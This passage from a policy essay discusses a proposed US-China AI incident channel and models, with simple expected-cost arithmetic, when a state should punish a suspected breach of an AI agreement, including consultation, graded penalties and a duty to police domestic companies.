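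Neither statement helps much on that point. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Progress since then has consisted mostly of meetings. Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first AI dialogue shortly before the summit, as part of their trade talks. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found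 no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. The Shenzhen summit in between produced only the unwritten understanding on military AI.

The parallel military talks show that even a promise to talk in a crisis needs the consent of several offices. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two sides agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Their officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, but the memorandum was still unfinished. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration.

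A channel is also useless if nobody answers. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases a leadership that had not yet agreed on its position had reason not to answer.

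Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help each side establish facts and intentions early. He thinks the channel could work without strategic trust because it rests on shared vulnerability. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out that the companies are not involved, a gap the two governments cannot fill by themselves. Without the companies' reports, Washington and Beijing may have nothing to pass on.

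The channel would also need a way to ask questions. In public descriptions, each government uses it to warn the other about incidents with its own models. But in a suspected breach, B has usually found something suspicious in A and wants an explanation. A rule requiring A to answer within 72 hours, and to say whether the system involved is still running, would let B use the channel for consultation as well as alerts.

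The AI channel is vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a government that walked out over tariffs might abandon the AI channel too. Some in Washington also resist giving the talks more authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He would probably see a joint team that investigated incidents inside American companies as that kind of drift.

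### When should B punish?

B may have to act before it knows who was responsible. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the breach was unauthorised or accidental, so that A's leaders are blameless. Suppose B loses 10 if it leaves a deliberate breach unanswered, because A learns that it can gain by cheating. B loses 4 if it punishes a blameless government, because doing so discredits the agreement's supporters in A and may bring retaliation. B loses nothing if it decides correctly.

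Punishing then has an expected cost of 4*p*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − *p*). Punishing is cheaper if

4*p* < 10 × (1 − *p*), or *p* < 10 ÷ 14, which is about 71 percent.

B should therefore punish even if it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a rogue company is the culprit. This result depends heavily on how much B would lose from each kind of mistake. If a mistaken punishment would destroy the whole agreement and B would lose 15, the threshold falls to 10 ÷ 25, or 40 percent. The American agencies' word "likely" implies that *p* is below 50 percent for the distillation campaigns, which would justify punishment with the first set of losses but not necessarily with the second.

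**Consultation** lets B improve its estimate before deciding whether to punish. Suppose *p* is 60 percent, and B shows A its evidence and asks to send inspectors. Suppose also that a blameless government would agree with probability 80 percent and a guilty one with probability 20 percent. If A agrees, *p* rises to 86 percent. If A refuses, it falls to 27 percent. By punishing only after a refusal, B cuts its expected loss from 2.4 to 1.28.

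However, consultation takes time, and in this example it is worthwhile only if the delay adds less than 2.8 to the loss from a deliberate breach. In a month of talks, 100,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Daley argues that detecting a run after its owner has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning, and calls for a rapid challenge process. The simplest remedy would be to require A to pause the suspected cluster during the talks.

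Graded penalties give B a response when it is unsure whether the other government is to blame. Daley suggests enhanced inspections or suspended market access, agreed in advance. Extra inspections would be useful here if they recovered most of what B would lose by ignoring a deliberate breach and did little harm to a blameless government.

| B's response | Cost if the breach was deliberate | Cost if A's leaders are blameless | Cheapest when *p* is |
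|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty | 0 | 4 | Below 50% |
| Extra inspections | 3 | 1 | Between 50% and 87.5% |
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | Above 87.5% |

B now imposes the full penalty only when A's leaders are more likely guilty than not. It also chooses to do nothing far less often. Even after A has agreed to admit inspectors and *p* has risen to 86 percent, a further period of extra inspections is slightly better than closing the case.

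**A duty to police one's own companies** would require A to stop a forbidden run on its territory, penalise whoever was responsible and report what happened, whether or not its leaders knew. B could then judge A by whether it did these things, without having to establish what its leaders knew. Treaties already contain similar rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to prevent banned activity anywhere under its control, so the Soviet government would have been in breach even if Biopreparat had deceived the whole Politburo.

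B can then punish A for failing to act, which is easier to observe than what A's president knew. A government that has ignored its duty deserves less sympathy, so punishing it should do B less harm. If that harm falls from 4 to 1, the threshold in the original rule rises from 71 to 91 percent. A's leaders also lose their reason to avoid finding out what their companies are doing.

The duty must not leave A worse off for reporting an accident than for hiding it. If A has a 20 percent chance of being caught hiding an accident, and the penalty is 20, the average penalty for hiding it is 4. The penalty for an accident that A reports itself must be lower than that. A company faces the same choice when it decides whether to tell its government, so the domestic rules also need a lower penalty for accidents that companies report themselves.

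B should also aim penalties at the culprit where it can, for instance by cutting off one company's chips or cloud contracts. A faction that wants the agreement to collapse might break it on purpose, hoping B will punish the whole country. Penalizing only that faction would deny it the result it wanted. Such penalties would do little if the faction is stronger than the government, as Yeltsin found with his own military. B may then have to negotiate with the people who control the laboratories as well as with the president who signed the agreement.
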